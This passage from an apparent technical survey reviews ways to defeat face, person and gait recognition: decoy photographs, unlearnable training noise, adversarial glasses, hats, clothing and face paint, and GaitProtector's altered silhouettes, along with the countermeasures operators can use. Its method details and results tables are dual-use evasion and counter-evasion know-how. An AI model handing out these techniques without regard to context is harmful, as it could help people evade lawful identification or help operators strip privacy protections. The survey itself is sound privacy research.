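At the Azure ratio, a person with 100 clean photographs online needs 3,600 decoys, or 360 people posting ten each. Recruiting more people doesn't reduce the average workload if each recruit also has 100 clean photographs and wants protection. Each member would still have to post an average of 3,600 decoys, whatever the size of the community. With access to the recogniser, the number of decoys needed per person falls to a few hundred, which is one reason Evtimov and colleagues suggest that governments could require face-search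 companies to disclose their models.

Someone also has to assign protectors to users. If one protector supplies most of a user's decoys, searches for the user will consistently return that protector, who may then get the attention meant for the user. A social network could distribute the work evenly and alter pictures automatically, but only on its own site. A browser extension could work across sites, but some participants would run old versions, choose poor targets or drop out. Protectors also need a target embedding for their decoys, and sharing embeddings creates a privacy risk because others can partly reconstruct a face from them.

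In a decentralised scheme, protectors may unknowingly target pictures that are already decoys for someone else. This did no harm in a simulation where everyone both gave and received protection. If the people giving protection differ from those receiving it, some users could end up with too few decoys and others with more than they need.

Evtimov and colleagues present the scheme as a way to create doubt about who is in a picture, and warn that it is not enough for anyone who must avoid being found. Their warning seems right, since an investigator can look through a few dozen results and see that the decoys still show other people.

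### Unlearnable images

Unlearnable images are meant for an operator who trains a network on the photographs. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, add noise that makes each photograph's label so easy to predict that the network has little reason to learn the face. With y as the label, the noise comes from the min-min problem

min_θ E[min_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y)], subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

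In this problem f_θ is a surrogate classifier with parameters θ, E is the average over the photographs, and L is the training loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The program alternates between training the surrogate for a few steps on the noisy photographs and adjusting the noise in small steps that lower the loss further. It stops once the surrogate makes almost no errors. Huang and colleagues call the noise error-minimising because it is meant to lower this loss, whereas evasion would normally raise it.

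The noise stalls learning by shrinking the loss. Suppose a classifier gives the right name a probability p of 0.5. The loss is 0.69, and training raises the score for that name in proportion to 1 − p, which is also 0.5. If the noise raises p to 0.99, the loss and 1 − p both fall to about 0.01. The update to the score is then fifty times smaller, so the photograph contributes almost nothing to training.

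Fawkes makes a classifier learn the wrong location in feature space for a person. With error-minimising noise, the classifier instead learns to associate the noise with the person's correct name, so it later fails to recognise them in a clean probe image, which lacks the noise.

*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) explains why networks learn such noise so readily. It found that the noise patterns are linearly separable, so a weighted sum of pixel values is enough to tell which label a pattern belongs to, whereas faces are far harder to tell apart. The researchers then generated separable patterns directly, without solving an optimisation problem, and these worked too.

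The protection depends on adding noise to all of a person's photographs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten everyday categories, Huang and colleagues cut a network's accuracy from 95% to 20% by adding noise to every training picture. With noise on only 80% of the pictures, accuracy was 87%. Training on the clean fifth alone gave 84%, so the noisy pictures added little, but the network could learn enough from the clean ones.

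In a test on faces, Huang and colleagues added noise to every training photograph of 50 people in the WebFace collection and left the other 10,525 people's photographs clean. A network trained on the whole collection recognised new photographs of the 50 people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. But the network could still determine fairly well whether two clean photographs from the group of 50 showed the same person, because it had learned to compare faces from the other 10,525. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that preventing this is much harder, and note that about 2,600 people's clean photographs are enough to train a good feature extractor. The comparisons fell to near chance only when they added noise to the whole collection.

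### Adversarial training and the WebFace-10 test

An operator can weaken error-minimising noise with adversarial training, which adds perturbations that raise the loss the noise keeps low. In Huang and colleagues' own test on CIFAR-10, this restored accuracy to 79%. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) addresses this with a min-min-max problem, in which the noise must keep the loss low even after the operator's program adds the worst perturbation it can find.

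*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021; again a different team from Protego's and Flux-Guard's) presents ADVIN, which arranges the labels in a circle and adds noise that gives each person's photographs features of the next person. If the order is Ana, Ben, Carla, then Ana's training photographs carry features of Ben, so the network learns that those features mean "Ana" and later labels a clean picture of Ben as Ana. ADVIN computes the noise on a network that is itself undergoing adversarial training, so the noise has to use features that such training doesn't remove.

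The face test used the ten people with the most photographs in WebFace, with 5,338 pictures for training and 1,340 clean ones for testing.

| Training photographs | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.18% | 81.34% |
| With ADVIN noise | 27.46% | 40.82% |

Adversarial training recovered some accuracy, but only to half the clean level. The noise therefore resists adversarial training better than Huang and colleagues' noise does, but the test conditions favoured it. The operator trained a new network to distinguish only ten people, and every training photograph of them carried noise. The method's default budget is also 32 levels, four times the usual 8. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reached 81% accuracy when a fifth of the pictures were clean, compared with 57% when every picture carried noise.

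### Compression, colour removal and cropping

Cheaper countermeasures also work. Converting pictures to greyscale removes noise that relies on differences between colours. A common formula for brightness is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. If the noise raises red by 8 levels and lowers green by 4, brightness changes by only

0.299 × 8 − 0.587 × 4 ≈ 0.04 levels.

The face remains recognisable without colour. Research on removing colour began soon after the original method. Zhang and colleagues list a 2021 paper called *Going Grayscale*. JPEG compression similarly discards faint fine detail, and many websites apply it to uploads anyway.

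Researchers have found several other weaknesses:

- Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, showed that very simple networks can detect every kind of unlearnable image known at the time, because the noise is so easy to separate. Their countermeasure combines strong random changes to the training pictures with perturbations from a simple network, which costs less than full adversarial training.
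- *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (2023) describes a way to restore the pictures. The operator adds random noise until it drowns the protective noise, then removes both with a model trained on similar, unprotected images.
- *ARMOR* (2025) reports that data augmentation, the random cropping and recolouring that most training already includes, weakens older noise. Its own method allows for augmentation when computing the noise. In one of its face tests, with 40 people protected, accuracy on everyone else stayed at 97%, so the operator's product would still work for other people.

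Cropping is an even more basic problem, because every face recogniser does it. Oh, Park and Lee (2026), in *Unlearnable Faces*, pasted faces of 50 to 200 pixels into larger scenes, added noise, and then cropped and resized the faces as an operator would before training. The crop discards all noise outside the face, and resizing smooths much of the rest. A new network trained on clean pictures of 25 people reached 73% accuracy. It reached 70% when Huang and colleagues' noise covered the whole scene, and 37% when the noise covered only the face. The same noise reduced accuracy from 70% to 7% in a test with 50 people that used full-size faces without cropping.

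LPID passes each picture through a simulated crop and resize while computing the noise, much as LowKey does with alignment. This raised the share of the noise's energy in the slowly varying patterns that survive resizing from 33% to 93%. The trained network's accuracy fell to 7%, close to the 4% expected from guessing, and stayed below 10% for three other network designs. JPEG compression at quality 85 before the crop raised accuracy to 21%. A user whose pictures go through a social network should therefore expect accuracy closer to 21% than to 7%. The test did not include the rotation that usually comes with alignment, and none of these studies tested gait.

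### Operators with a ready-made extractor

Oh and colleagues assume that the operator trains a recogniser from scratch, which few operators would do. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what changes when training starts from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday pictures. The table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures after training on protected ones. Guessing would give 10%.

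| Noise on the training pictures | Network trained from scratch | Pretrained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84% |
| Huang and colleagues' error-minimising noise | 16% | 62% |
| The min-min-max version | 15% | 74% |
| Directly generated separable patterns | 14% | 54% |
| BAIT, Li and colleagues' own method | 10% | 14% |

A pretrained network already has features for telling objects apart, so it can connect these with the labels instead of relying on the noise. BAIT tries to make the network rely on the noise anyway. It takes a picture from one category, adds the noise pattern of another, and adjusts the pattern until the network gives the second category's label. The protection survived JPEG compression down to quality 20, where accuracy was 27%, but at quality 10 accuracy rose to 68%. Li and colleagues did not test faces.

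BAIT still needs the operator to train on the protected pictures. A face-search service with a ready-made extractor does not train on them, so the noise cannot act as a shortcut. The objective used to compute error-minimising noise also has no term that moves a photograph's embedding away from the user's other pictures. The noise may shift the embedding a little by accident, but extractors tolerate small changes that were not designed to fool them. The user's protected photograph will probably match a clean probe almost as well as before.

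The choice between gallery poisoning and training-set poisoning therefore depends on what the operator does with the pictures:

| What the operator does with the user's photographs | LowKey | Unlearnable noise |
|---|---|---|
| Stores embeddings from a fixed extractor and searches them | Designed for this case | No training, so no shortcut to learn |
| Trains a small classifier on embeddings from a fixed extractor | The classifier learns from displaced embeddings | Can work only if the embeddings preserve the noise |
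| Continues training a pretrained network | Not tested in the original paper | Older noise largely fails; BAIT worked on everyday pictures |
| Trains a new network from scratch | Not tested in the original paper | Designed for this case, if all of the user's pictures carry noise |

Someone hiding from a search service needs the method in the LowKey column. Unlearnable noise is more useful to the owner of an image collection, such as a photo-sharing site that wants to stop others from training on its pictures. The site can alter every image at once, which no single user can do.

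## Patterns worn on the face or body

People can't edit the pictures a street camera takes of them. Fawkes and LowKey deal with such pictures in advance by corrupting what the recogniser has learned or stored. The alternative is to change what the camera records by wearing glasses, a hat, face paint or printed clothes. Hasan, Guest and Deravi (2023) note in *Presentation-Level Privacy Protection Techniques for Automated Face Recognition* that this leaves control with the person in the picture, however the recogniser is designed. Like other forms of evasion, it can work even if the gallery contains clean photographs of that person.

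### What a pattern has to survive

A barely visible perturbation does not work on a real face. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues fooled a recogniser with edited photographs in which the pixels of the face changed by only 1.7 levels on average. But printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, which would overwhelm such a faint change. Wearable patterns are therefore strong and cover a limited area. Sharif and colleagues used spectacle frames that took up about 6.5% of the aligned face picture.

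Printing is only the first difficulty. Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, add changing light, the limits of each camera, distance, viewing angle, a body that bends and moves, and networks of cameras with different settings. They describe most methods with one formula:

min_p E[L_task(T(M(p, x)))] + L_physical(p).

Here p is the pattern and x is a photograph of the wearer. M puts the pattern on the accessory and the accessory on the wearer, and T is a random change of brightness, blur, size or position. L_task measures how well the recogniser still works. Evasion methods for posted photographs also average over T, but here the average has to cover a wider range of conditions.

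L_physical usually has two parts. The first is total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(p) = Σ √[(pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²].

In a single row, the penalty is 3 for the values 0, 1, 0, 1 and only 1 for 0, 0, 1, 1. The term favours broad patches of colour, which a camera can still resolve from a few metres away. The second part is a non-printability score. In one common version, each pixel's penalty is its distance from the nearest colour the printer can produce, so a pixel with a red value of 1.0 has a penalty of 0.1 if the printer's strongest red is 0.9. Sharif and colleagues found their printable colours by printing a large palette, photographing it and reducing the result to 30 colours.

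### Three systems to hide from

Reports of "invisibility" clothing often mix up three different goals.

| Goal | What the system does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Evading detection | Draws a box around each face or person | No box |
| Evading face identification | Compares a face embedding with a gallery | The box is there, but the face doesn't match the user |
| Evading person re-identification | Compares whole-body pictures from different cameras | Pictures of the user from two cameras don't match |

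A pattern that achieves one of these goals may not help with the others. If a shirt defeats a person detector, a separate face detector can still find the wearer's face. Someone whose hat defeats face identification can still be re-identified by their coat and trousers. Evading detection has the widest effect when it works, because later stages then have no image to process.

### CV Dazzle, glasses and a hat

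Around 2010, the artist Adam Harvey designed CV Dazzle, a set of hairstyles and makeup meant to stop software from finding a face. He designed the styles by hand, observing how Viola-Jones, the dominant face detector at the time, worked. Viola-Jones puts each part of a picture through a series of tests and discards it after one failure, so a style only has to make the face fail once. Detectors have improved a great deal since. Hasan and colleagues report an accuracy of 41% for Viola-Jones and 96% for SCRFD, a detector from 2021, on a difficult set of photographs called WIDER FACE, so a style's success against Viola-Jones is little evidence that it would work against SCRFD.

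Sharif and colleagues used optimisation instead of hand design to create patterns for glasses frames that would prevent correct identification. The printed frames cost about 22 cents a pair. Three of the researchers wore them to test two recognisers whose internals they knew, one trained to identify ten people and the other 143. In five of the six combinations of wearer and recogniser, the wearer was identified as somebody else in 97% to 100% of photographs. In the sixth, the standard frames never worked, probably because the wearer was the only person in that recogniser's training set who wore glasses, so glasses counted as evidence for him. Larger frames worked in 80% of his photographs. All the photographs were taken in a room without outside windows, with the wearer at a fixed distance and keeping a neutral expression.

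Komkov and Petiushko (2019), in *AdvHat*, attacked embeddings instead of a fixed list of names. They computed a rectangular sticker for the front of a hat by minimising

cos(e_x, e_a) + λ TV(p),

where e_x is the embedding of the face with the sticker and e_a that of an ordinary photograph of the same person. Their program bent the sticker into a parabola and tilted it, as a hat would, before projecting it onto the photograph and aligning the face. (They left out the non-printability score because it made no difference.) The finished stickers looked a little like raised eyebrows.

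Ten people aged 5 to 36 wore their own printed stickers in front of a camera. Similarity to the ordinary photograph fell by more than 0.5 for everyone except two children, and stayed above 0.2 for only one person. Four of the ten then tried other head positions and lighting. The stickers still lowered similarity, but by less as the head tilted back and the sticker took up less of the picture. They were also less effective against recognisers other than ArcFace, the network used to compute them.

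Later designs put the pattern on other surfaces. *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes fabric face masks printed with a perturbation that follows the contours of the face. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) uses a phone screen, which avoids printing and lets the user adjust the brightness. Holding up a phone may be acceptable at a door that unlocks by face recognition, but would look odd on a street.

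### Clothes against person detectors

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) computed a pattern for a board about 40 cm square, held in front of the body to hide a person from the YOLOv2 detector. YOLOv2 gives each candidate box one score for containing any object and a separate score for each kind of object. Lowering only the "person" score worked badly because the detector tended to report some other object instead. One pattern that lowered both scores looked like a teddy bear. Lowering the object score alone worked best. The detector still found 26% of the people it had found before, compared with 87% when the board carried random noise.

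Those rates come from patterns that software pasted into photographs. The printed board seemed to work on video, but Thys and colleagues don't report how often. It had to be near the middle of the body, and the pattern transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design.

A board or a single printed patch also has to face the camera. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023) notes that success drops sharply when the viewing angle changes, and that repeating the patch all over the clothes helps. Newer methods compute the pattern while rendering a clothed 3D figure from many directions. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made a shirt and trousers this way and filmed two men turning in circles in them. The detector Faster R-CNN missed the men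 in 96% of frames. Nine versions of it with added defences each missed them in at least 64%, but the team had included defended detectors when optimising the pattern. *AdvTiles* (August 2026) reported an average success rate of 86% across several detectors for a camouflage pattern made of small adjustable tiles, and tests with real clothes confirmed that it works at different distances and angles.

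A success rate per frame can make the clothes seem more effective than they are. Someone who crosses a camera's view in ten seconds appears in 250 frames at 25 frames a second, and a 96% success rate leaves ten in which the detector finds them. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) argue that evading detection in single frames may have little practical effect if the system can recover the person's identity over time. They want tests to measure whether a tracker keeps each path matched to the right identity.

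Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, go some way towards this by optimising a shirt, trousers and hat over whole walking sequences. Their program simulates how the cloth moves and gives each frame t the weight

wₜ = exp(γLₜ) / Σₖ exp(γLₖ),

where Lₜ is the detector's confidence in that frame and γ is 2. If the confidence is 0.9 in one frame and 0.1 in another, the weights are 0.83 and 0.17, so the optimisation works mainly on the frame that would give the wearer away. The printed clothes also suppressed detection in indoor and outdoor recordings. But the team's main success rate is still the share of frames in which detection fails, averaged over videos. It is not the share of videos in which the detector never finds the wearer, and none of this measures identification.

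At night, the camera may record heat as well as visible light, and a printed colour pattern may not affect the thermal image. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) tested clothes designed to evade detection in both kinds of image. Volunteers in groups of two to four stood 2 to 15 metres from an iPhone and a thermal camera that together filmed them from all sides, and the clothes evaded several detectors that combine the two images. The test did not include a network of cameras that track a person from one camera to the next.

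### Matching one person across cameras

Person re-identification uses a picture of someone from one camera to find them in pictures from other cameras. It relies on the appearance of the whole body, including clothes, so it can work when the face is turned away.

A pattern worn to defeat person re-identification has to change the distances between embeddings. As in face search, there is no class label to change, because the network does not need to have trained on the people it matches. Market-1501, a standard re-identification dataset, has 751 people for training and 750 different people for testing.

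The user wears the same shirt past every camera, so a striking pattern may make the pictures easier to match, just as photographs with the same mask can match each other. The pattern therefore has to change the embedding differently in each view. Suppose the user's embeddings from cameras A and B are at 0 and 20 degrees. If the pattern turns the first by −50 degrees and the second by +50, they end up 120 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of −0.5.

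Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *advPattern*, found a way to compute such a pattern. They rely on the fact that each camera gives its pictures a common style, which differs from that of other cameras. Their program repeatedly draws three pictures of the user, two from one camera (x and x₊) and one from another (x₋), adds the pattern to each in the right perspective, and minimises

s(x, x₋) − β s(x, x₊) + κ TV(p),

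where s is the recogniser's similarity score. The first term separates the cameras. The second keeps pictures from the same camera together, which makes the effect more consistent as the user moves around, but it also means that the pattern does nothing to stop one camera from following its wearer. Instead of a non-printability score, which they found hard to balance with the other terms, Wang and colleagues simply excluded very bright and saturated colours.

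The usual summary of their results is that rank-1 matching fell from 87.9% to 27.1%. The conditions were these:

- The team had full access to the recogniser and took the pictures for the optimisation from the positions of its cameras.
- Five people wore printed patterns and stood at 14 positions, about 4 to 10 metres from the camera.
- The gallery held 12 pictures of the wearer from other cameras, also with the pattern, and pictures of 779 other people.

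The 87.9% and 27.1% figures describe different groups of people. The 87.9% is the recogniser's score on the team's whole collection of 30 people in ordinary clothes. For the five wearers without the pattern, the results at each position imply a rate of 100%. With the pattern, the 14 published rates average 25.7%, not 27.1%, so the drop for the same five people is larger than the widely quoted one. The drop also varied widely by position. The recogniser never ranked the wearer first at four positions, but did so 80% of the time at one nearly nine metres away and at an oblique angle.

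The similarity between pictures of the same wearer fell by only 0.14 on average, to 0.69. The drop was often large enough for a stranger to rank first, but the wearer may well have ranked just below, and the team reports no top-five or top-ten rates for the printed patterns.

Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026), in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, tested patches against an unknown recogniser and patches that have to look natural. They trained a network to generate a patch in a single pass, using OSNet, a small re-identification network, as the surrogate. For the natural-looking version, the network alters an image generator's internal code for a picture. The figures are rank-1 rates on Market-1501.

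| Patch on the probe | OSNet (the surrogate) | ResNet-50 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97% |
| Random | 98% | 96% |
| Optimised, conspicuous | 0.9% | 5% |
| Optimised, natural-looking | 9.2% | 87% |

The natural-looking patch lost nearly all its effect on the unseen network. Even the 5% for the conspicuous patch was measured under favourable conditions, since both networks had trained on the same collection and software pasted the patches into the pictures. The method also puts the patch only on the probe, which avoids the problem of the same shirt appearing on both sides of the comparison. Making the patch three times smaller restored much of the matching accuracy.

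### Adversarial Camouflage: stripes and chevrons in face paint

Glasses, stickers and clothes all require someone to reproduce a detailed print. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern simple enough to paint on any face by hand. They allowed only stripes or chevrons, defined by their width, angle and colours. A two-colour pattern takes eight numbers to describe, compared with 37,632 for a perturbation of an aligned face. No stripe could be narrower than a sixteenth of the picture, because nobody could paint a narrower one accurately.

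The search starts from a random pattern and repeats these steps:

1. A face-parsing network labels the parts of an aligned face, and the program blends the pattern into the areas suitable for paint at 40% opacity.
2. The recogniser computes embeddings of the painted faces, and the program measures their average cosine similarity to reference embeddings of the same people.
3. The program follows the gradient to change the width, angle and colours so that this similarity falls.
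4. It clips the numbers to their permitted ranges. In a "constrained" mode, it also keeps each colour close to one on an approved list, for users who need to blend in.

The search stops after 500 rounds, or after 100 without progress, and keeps the pattern that gives the lowest recognition accuracy. Because the search averages over many faces, it produces one pattern for everybody. The best patterns tended to be diagonal and fairly narrow, and chevrons worked better than stripes, but no colours stood out.

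Borsukiewicz and colleagues computed patterns using four recognisers and tested them on ten. Seven were convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring areas of an image, and three were transformers, which can directly relate distant parts of the face. As a flat overlay, a chevron computed using the transformer TransFace cut accuracy to 47% on TransFace, 53% on a 50-layer convolutional network and 2% on a version of FaceNet.

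Next, they had ChatGPT's image generator paint the patterns onto 92 photographs of 32 people, because patterns added this way follow the shape of the face better than an overlay. Finally, they painted the patterns on 20 volunteers of varied ethnic backgrounds, which took five to ten minutes per pattern. They took 1,120 photographs of the volunteers in five poses and at two distances, with and without glasses for those who normally wear them. The table gives the average accuracy of the ten recognisers at confirming that two photographs show the same person.

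| Pattern | Generated pictures | Painted volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99.5% |
| Random | 88% | 94.9% |
| Best stripes in approved colours | 69% | 82.8% |
| Best chevron in any colours | 26% | 80.2% |

The simulation ranked the patterns correctly but greatly overstated how well they worked. The averages for real faces also combine very different results from different recognisers. With the best chevron, accuracy was 49% and 55% on the two versions of the older FaceNet design, but 91% to 94% on the transformers and 95% on the largest convolutional network. A user has to expect an operator's recogniser to perform more like the transformers and the largest convolutional network than like FaceNet.

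Some of the test conditions favoured the recognisers. All of a volunteer's photographs were taken on the same day, in good light and at high quality, and the team set the decision thresholds using unpainted photographs from that session. An old photograph in a large gallery would be harder to match. Several volunteers reported that Face ID would not unlock their phones while they wore an optimised pattern. The team suggests that a phone's threshold is especially strict and that the paint might work better in searches among very large numbers of people. That is plausible, because the patterns lowered the similarity scores, though often not below the threshold. But the team didn't test such a search, and several seconds of video would give a recogniser many chances to find a match. If each comparison failed 20% of the time and failures were independent, five comparisons would all fail only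 0.03% of the time. Frames of the same painted face are not independent, so the true figure would be higher, but probably still too low for someone to rely on the paint.

### Being noticed by people

Face paint that confuses a recogniser also makes its wearer easy for people to spot and describe. A guard watching the screens can follow someone with chevrons painted on their face without any software. Borsukiewicz and colleagues concede that covering the face would usually be simpler and give stronger anonymity. They see the paint as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive, for example at a lawful protest, where many people could wear it and no one would stand out.

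Sharif and colleagues chose glasses because someone whose glasses defeat a shop's cameras can plausibly blame a software error. They did not test whether onlookers would accept the printed frames as ordinary glasses, leaving that to a later study with human judges. The 2023 work on natural-looking clothes recruited 93 people to rate how natural different outfits looked. Camouflage seems a sensible compromise for clothes, since people already wear it, but Claudel and colleagues' results suggest that an inconspicuous pattern may protect against re-identification only when the wearer already knows the recogniser.

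To avoid re-identification, a user can also take off their coat between two cameras, which requires no access to the recogniser. This is unlikely to attract the attention of human supervisors, which is why Wang and colleagues reject changes of appearance, though a disguise may. Taking off a coat does not hide the face, however, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that a system can combine the face with gait, which neither this method nor face paint is designed to change.

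## Hiding a person's gait in video

Gait recognition identifies people by how they walk. It works even when a face is too far away to recognise or turned away from the camera. Most gait recognisers discard the colour and texture of clothes, so a printed pattern that defeats re-identification may not work against them.

### From video to embedding

Shen, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Gait Recognition*, describe the usual process. Software first detects a walker and tracks them from frame to frame. It then reduces each frame to a simpler representation, and *MMGait* (2026) divides recognisers into two groups according to which one they use:

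- **Silhouettes.** A segmentation network marks every pixel as person (white, or 1) or background (black, or 0). Silhouettes work at low resolution, but they change with clothing and camera angle.
- **Skeletons.** A pose-estimation network records the positions of joints such as the knees and elbows. Skeletons depend less on clothing but need accurate joint positions, which are hard to get from poor video.

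A feature extractor turns the whole sequence into an embedding, which the recogniser compares with a gallery, as it would for a face. Older extractors often start from a gait energy image, the pixel-by-pixel average of the silhouettes over a walking cycle. GaitSet, a widely used recogniser from 2018, extracts features from each silhouette separately and then pools them, ignoring the order of the frames. Other extractors also learn from the order.

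Accuracy depends heavily on the footage. Shen and colleagues report that the best systems ranked the right person first for 98% of sequences in a controlled collection of over 10,000 people, but for only a little over 70% in an outdoor collection of over 20,000. *RobustGait* (Sayera, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested a recogniser trained on CASIA-B, a standard laboratory collection of 124 people, on real surveillance video without further training. The recogniser ranked the right person first only 6% of the time. An operator therefore needs training data that resembles its own footage before gait recognition becomes much of a threat.

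### Why faint noise fails on silhouettes

A face perturbation typically changes each colour value by up to 16 levels out of 255. On a silhouette, a change of 16 levels moves a black pixel from 0 to 0.06 and a white one from 1 to 0.94. If the recogniser rounds every pixel to the nearer of 0 and 1, the perturbation disappears. A change survives only if it crosses 0.5, and then it shows up as a white speck in the background or a hole in the body. Such changes are least conspicuous at the edge of the silhouette, where a loose sleeve could also cause a shift of one pixel, so some newer attacks concentrate there.

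Noise added to the original video can affect the recogniser only by changing the outline that the segmentation network draws. He, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Sparse Adversarial Attack on Sequence-based Gait Recognition*, conclude that perturbing the source video does not work. That is probably too strong, since segmentation networks also make mistakes. Sayera and colleagues found that ordinary blur, sensor noise and obstructions in a video damage the silhouettes and lower accuracy. But these corruptions can be easy to see, and a user who wanted to calculate fainter noise would have to allow for both an unknown segmentation network and an unknown recogniser.

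Stored silhouettes are not perfectly black and white. *GaitProtector* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports intermediate greys in about 2.8% of pixels in two collections, and most recognisers accept these greys without rounding them. A faint perturbation can therefore succeed in an experiment but fail against an operator who rounds each pixel to black or white.

### Replacing a few frames

He and colleagues avoided pixel noise by replacing whole silhouettes. They trained a generator G to turn a code z, a list of 128 numbers, into a realistic silhouette. The program replaces a few frames of a walking sequence X with generated ones to form X′, and then searches for the codes that minimise, in simplified form,

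cos(f(X′), f(X)) − λ ln D(G(z)).

Here f is the gait recogniser's feature extractor, and D is a second network's estimate of the probability that a silhouette is real. The first term moves the embedding away from the walker's, and the second keeps the new frames looking like people. The search takes 100 steps of the momentum method used for faces, but changes the codes instead of the pixels.

In one test, He and colleagues used GaitSet to identify the 20 people in CASIA-A, a smaller collection that it had not trained on.

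| Share of frames replaced | GaitSet's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.8% |
| 1 in 40 | 28.3% |
| 1 in 20 | 15.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 5.1% |

Adding frames works as well as replacing them. In a separate test on 30-frame sequences, one added silhouette fooled GaitSet 52% of the time, two fooled it 85% of the time and three 96%. The added frames must be optimised. When He and colleagues inserted real silhouettes of other people, or silhouettes generated from random codes, accuracy fell only slightly. Standard noise methods were also less effective than the optimised frames, even with no limit on how much each pixel could change, but they ran for at most 20 steps.

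These results assume full access to GaitSet. He and colleagues also replaced one frame in 40 and gave the altered sequences to GaitGAN, a recogniser that uses gait energy images, which average the frames. Its accuracy fell only from 52.2% to 49.1%. Averaging explains much of this, because changing one frame in 40 can't change any pixel of the average by more than 1/40 of the full range. GaitSet's usual code instead keeps the largest value of each feature across all frames. If a feature is 0.2 in 29 frames and 0.9 in one altered frame, the average is 0.22 but the maximum is 0.9, so the altered frame alone sets the value GaitSet uses. Replacing a larger share of frames might have had more effect on GaitGAN, but He and colleagues did not test this.

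The altered frames are also fairly easy to find. Each one looks like a person, but its pose doesn't fit the frames before and after it. An operator could drop the frames that break the movement, and GaitSet would still work because it accepts any number of frames.

### GaitProtector

GaitProtector changes the whole sequence, so that the movement stays continuous. It uses a diffusion model trained to generate short videos, and it leaves that model's parameters unchanged. To protect a person's walk, the user chooses a target, a walking sequence of somebody else. The program then works on 30 silhouettes at a time:

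1. An encoder compresses the silhouettes into a code. The program runs the diffusion process backwards to add noise to this code, stopping at step 3 of 20. The code then still contains the walker's general shape and movement but leaves room for changes.
2. The diffusion model removes the noise again, and a decoder turns the result into a video with shades of grey.
3. Soft binarisation pushes each grey value v towards black or white using σ((v − 0.5)/0.1), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. A value of 0.6 becomes 0.73, and 0.8 becomes 0.95. Plain rounding would have a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the program could not optimise through it.
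4. Two surrogate recognisers compute embeddings of the result, and the program averages this loss over them:

   1.5 × [1 − cos(protected, target)] + 0.1 × cos(protected, source).

5. The program adjusts the noisy code to lower the loss and returns to step 2, for 50 rounds in total.

GaitProtector's loss, like TIP-IM's, combines impersonation with dodging. It weights attraction to the target 15 times as heavily as repulsion from the source (the person who needs protection), so GaitProtector is mainly an impersonation method. Duan and colleagues argue that repulsion alone leaves the program so unconstrained that it distorts the silhouettes, whereas a real target keeps the result close to a plausible human walk.

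### Results on 120 pairs

Duan and colleagues took 15 people from CASIA-B as sources and two others as targets, and formed 120 pairs of sequences. They used three recognisers, GaitBase, DeepGaitV2 and SwinGait. In each round, two served as surrogates and the third did the identification. The surrogates had been trained on a different dataset from the test recogniser, so this was a stricter test of transfer than in many face studies. The gallery held clean sequences.

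The table shows averages over the three test recognisers, all of which first rounded the silhouettes to black and white. Contour editing, the comparison method, moves the outline directly. The "someone else" column is what remains after the other two. Fréchet video distance measures how much the altered videos differ statistically from the originals, so lower is better.

| Method | Walker ranked first | Target ranked first | Someone else ranked first | Fréchet video distance |
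|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | – | – | – |
| Contour editing | 5.0% | 30.3% | 64.7% | 145 |
| GaitProtector without a target | 7.8% | 0% | 92.2% | 354 |
| GaitProtector without the diffusion steps | 31.4% | 22.5% | 46.1% | 418 |
| Full GaitProtector | 20.0% | 47.5% | 32.5% | 129 |

The abstract's better figures, a fall in identification from 89.6% to 15.0% and an impersonation rate of 56.7%, are for DeepGaitV2 alone. GaitBase still identified the walker in 31.7% of sequences. The rates for unaltered video seem to come from a different set of sequences, since 89.6% of 120 sequences is not a whole number.

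Contour editing is better for someone who only wants to avoid identification, since it left a quarter as many walkers identifiable as GaitProtector did. However, it makes their outlines jagged and less human. How much worse the result looks depends on the measure. The two methods have nearly the same structural similarity to the original (0.81) and fairly close video distances, but GaitProtector does clearly better on LPIPS, the measure of visible difference that LowKey uses.

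Even with the full method, a third of the sequences matched neither the walker nor the target, so strangers can still be matched even if the target has agreed to the role. Impersonation also worked less well when the source and target differed in camera angle or clothing. The CASIA-B results include only the top match, so they don't show how often the walker came second.

### Scoliosis screening

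The argument for preserving the shape of the walk is that it has medical uses. Scoliosis1K contains walking silhouettes of over 1,000 people, labelled for signs of scoliosis, a sideways curvature of the spine. Duan and colleagues altered 150 of its sequences, all towards one target, and tested an existing screening network on them. The network's accuracy was 91.4% on the originals, 74.2% after GaitProtector and 59.3% after contour editing.

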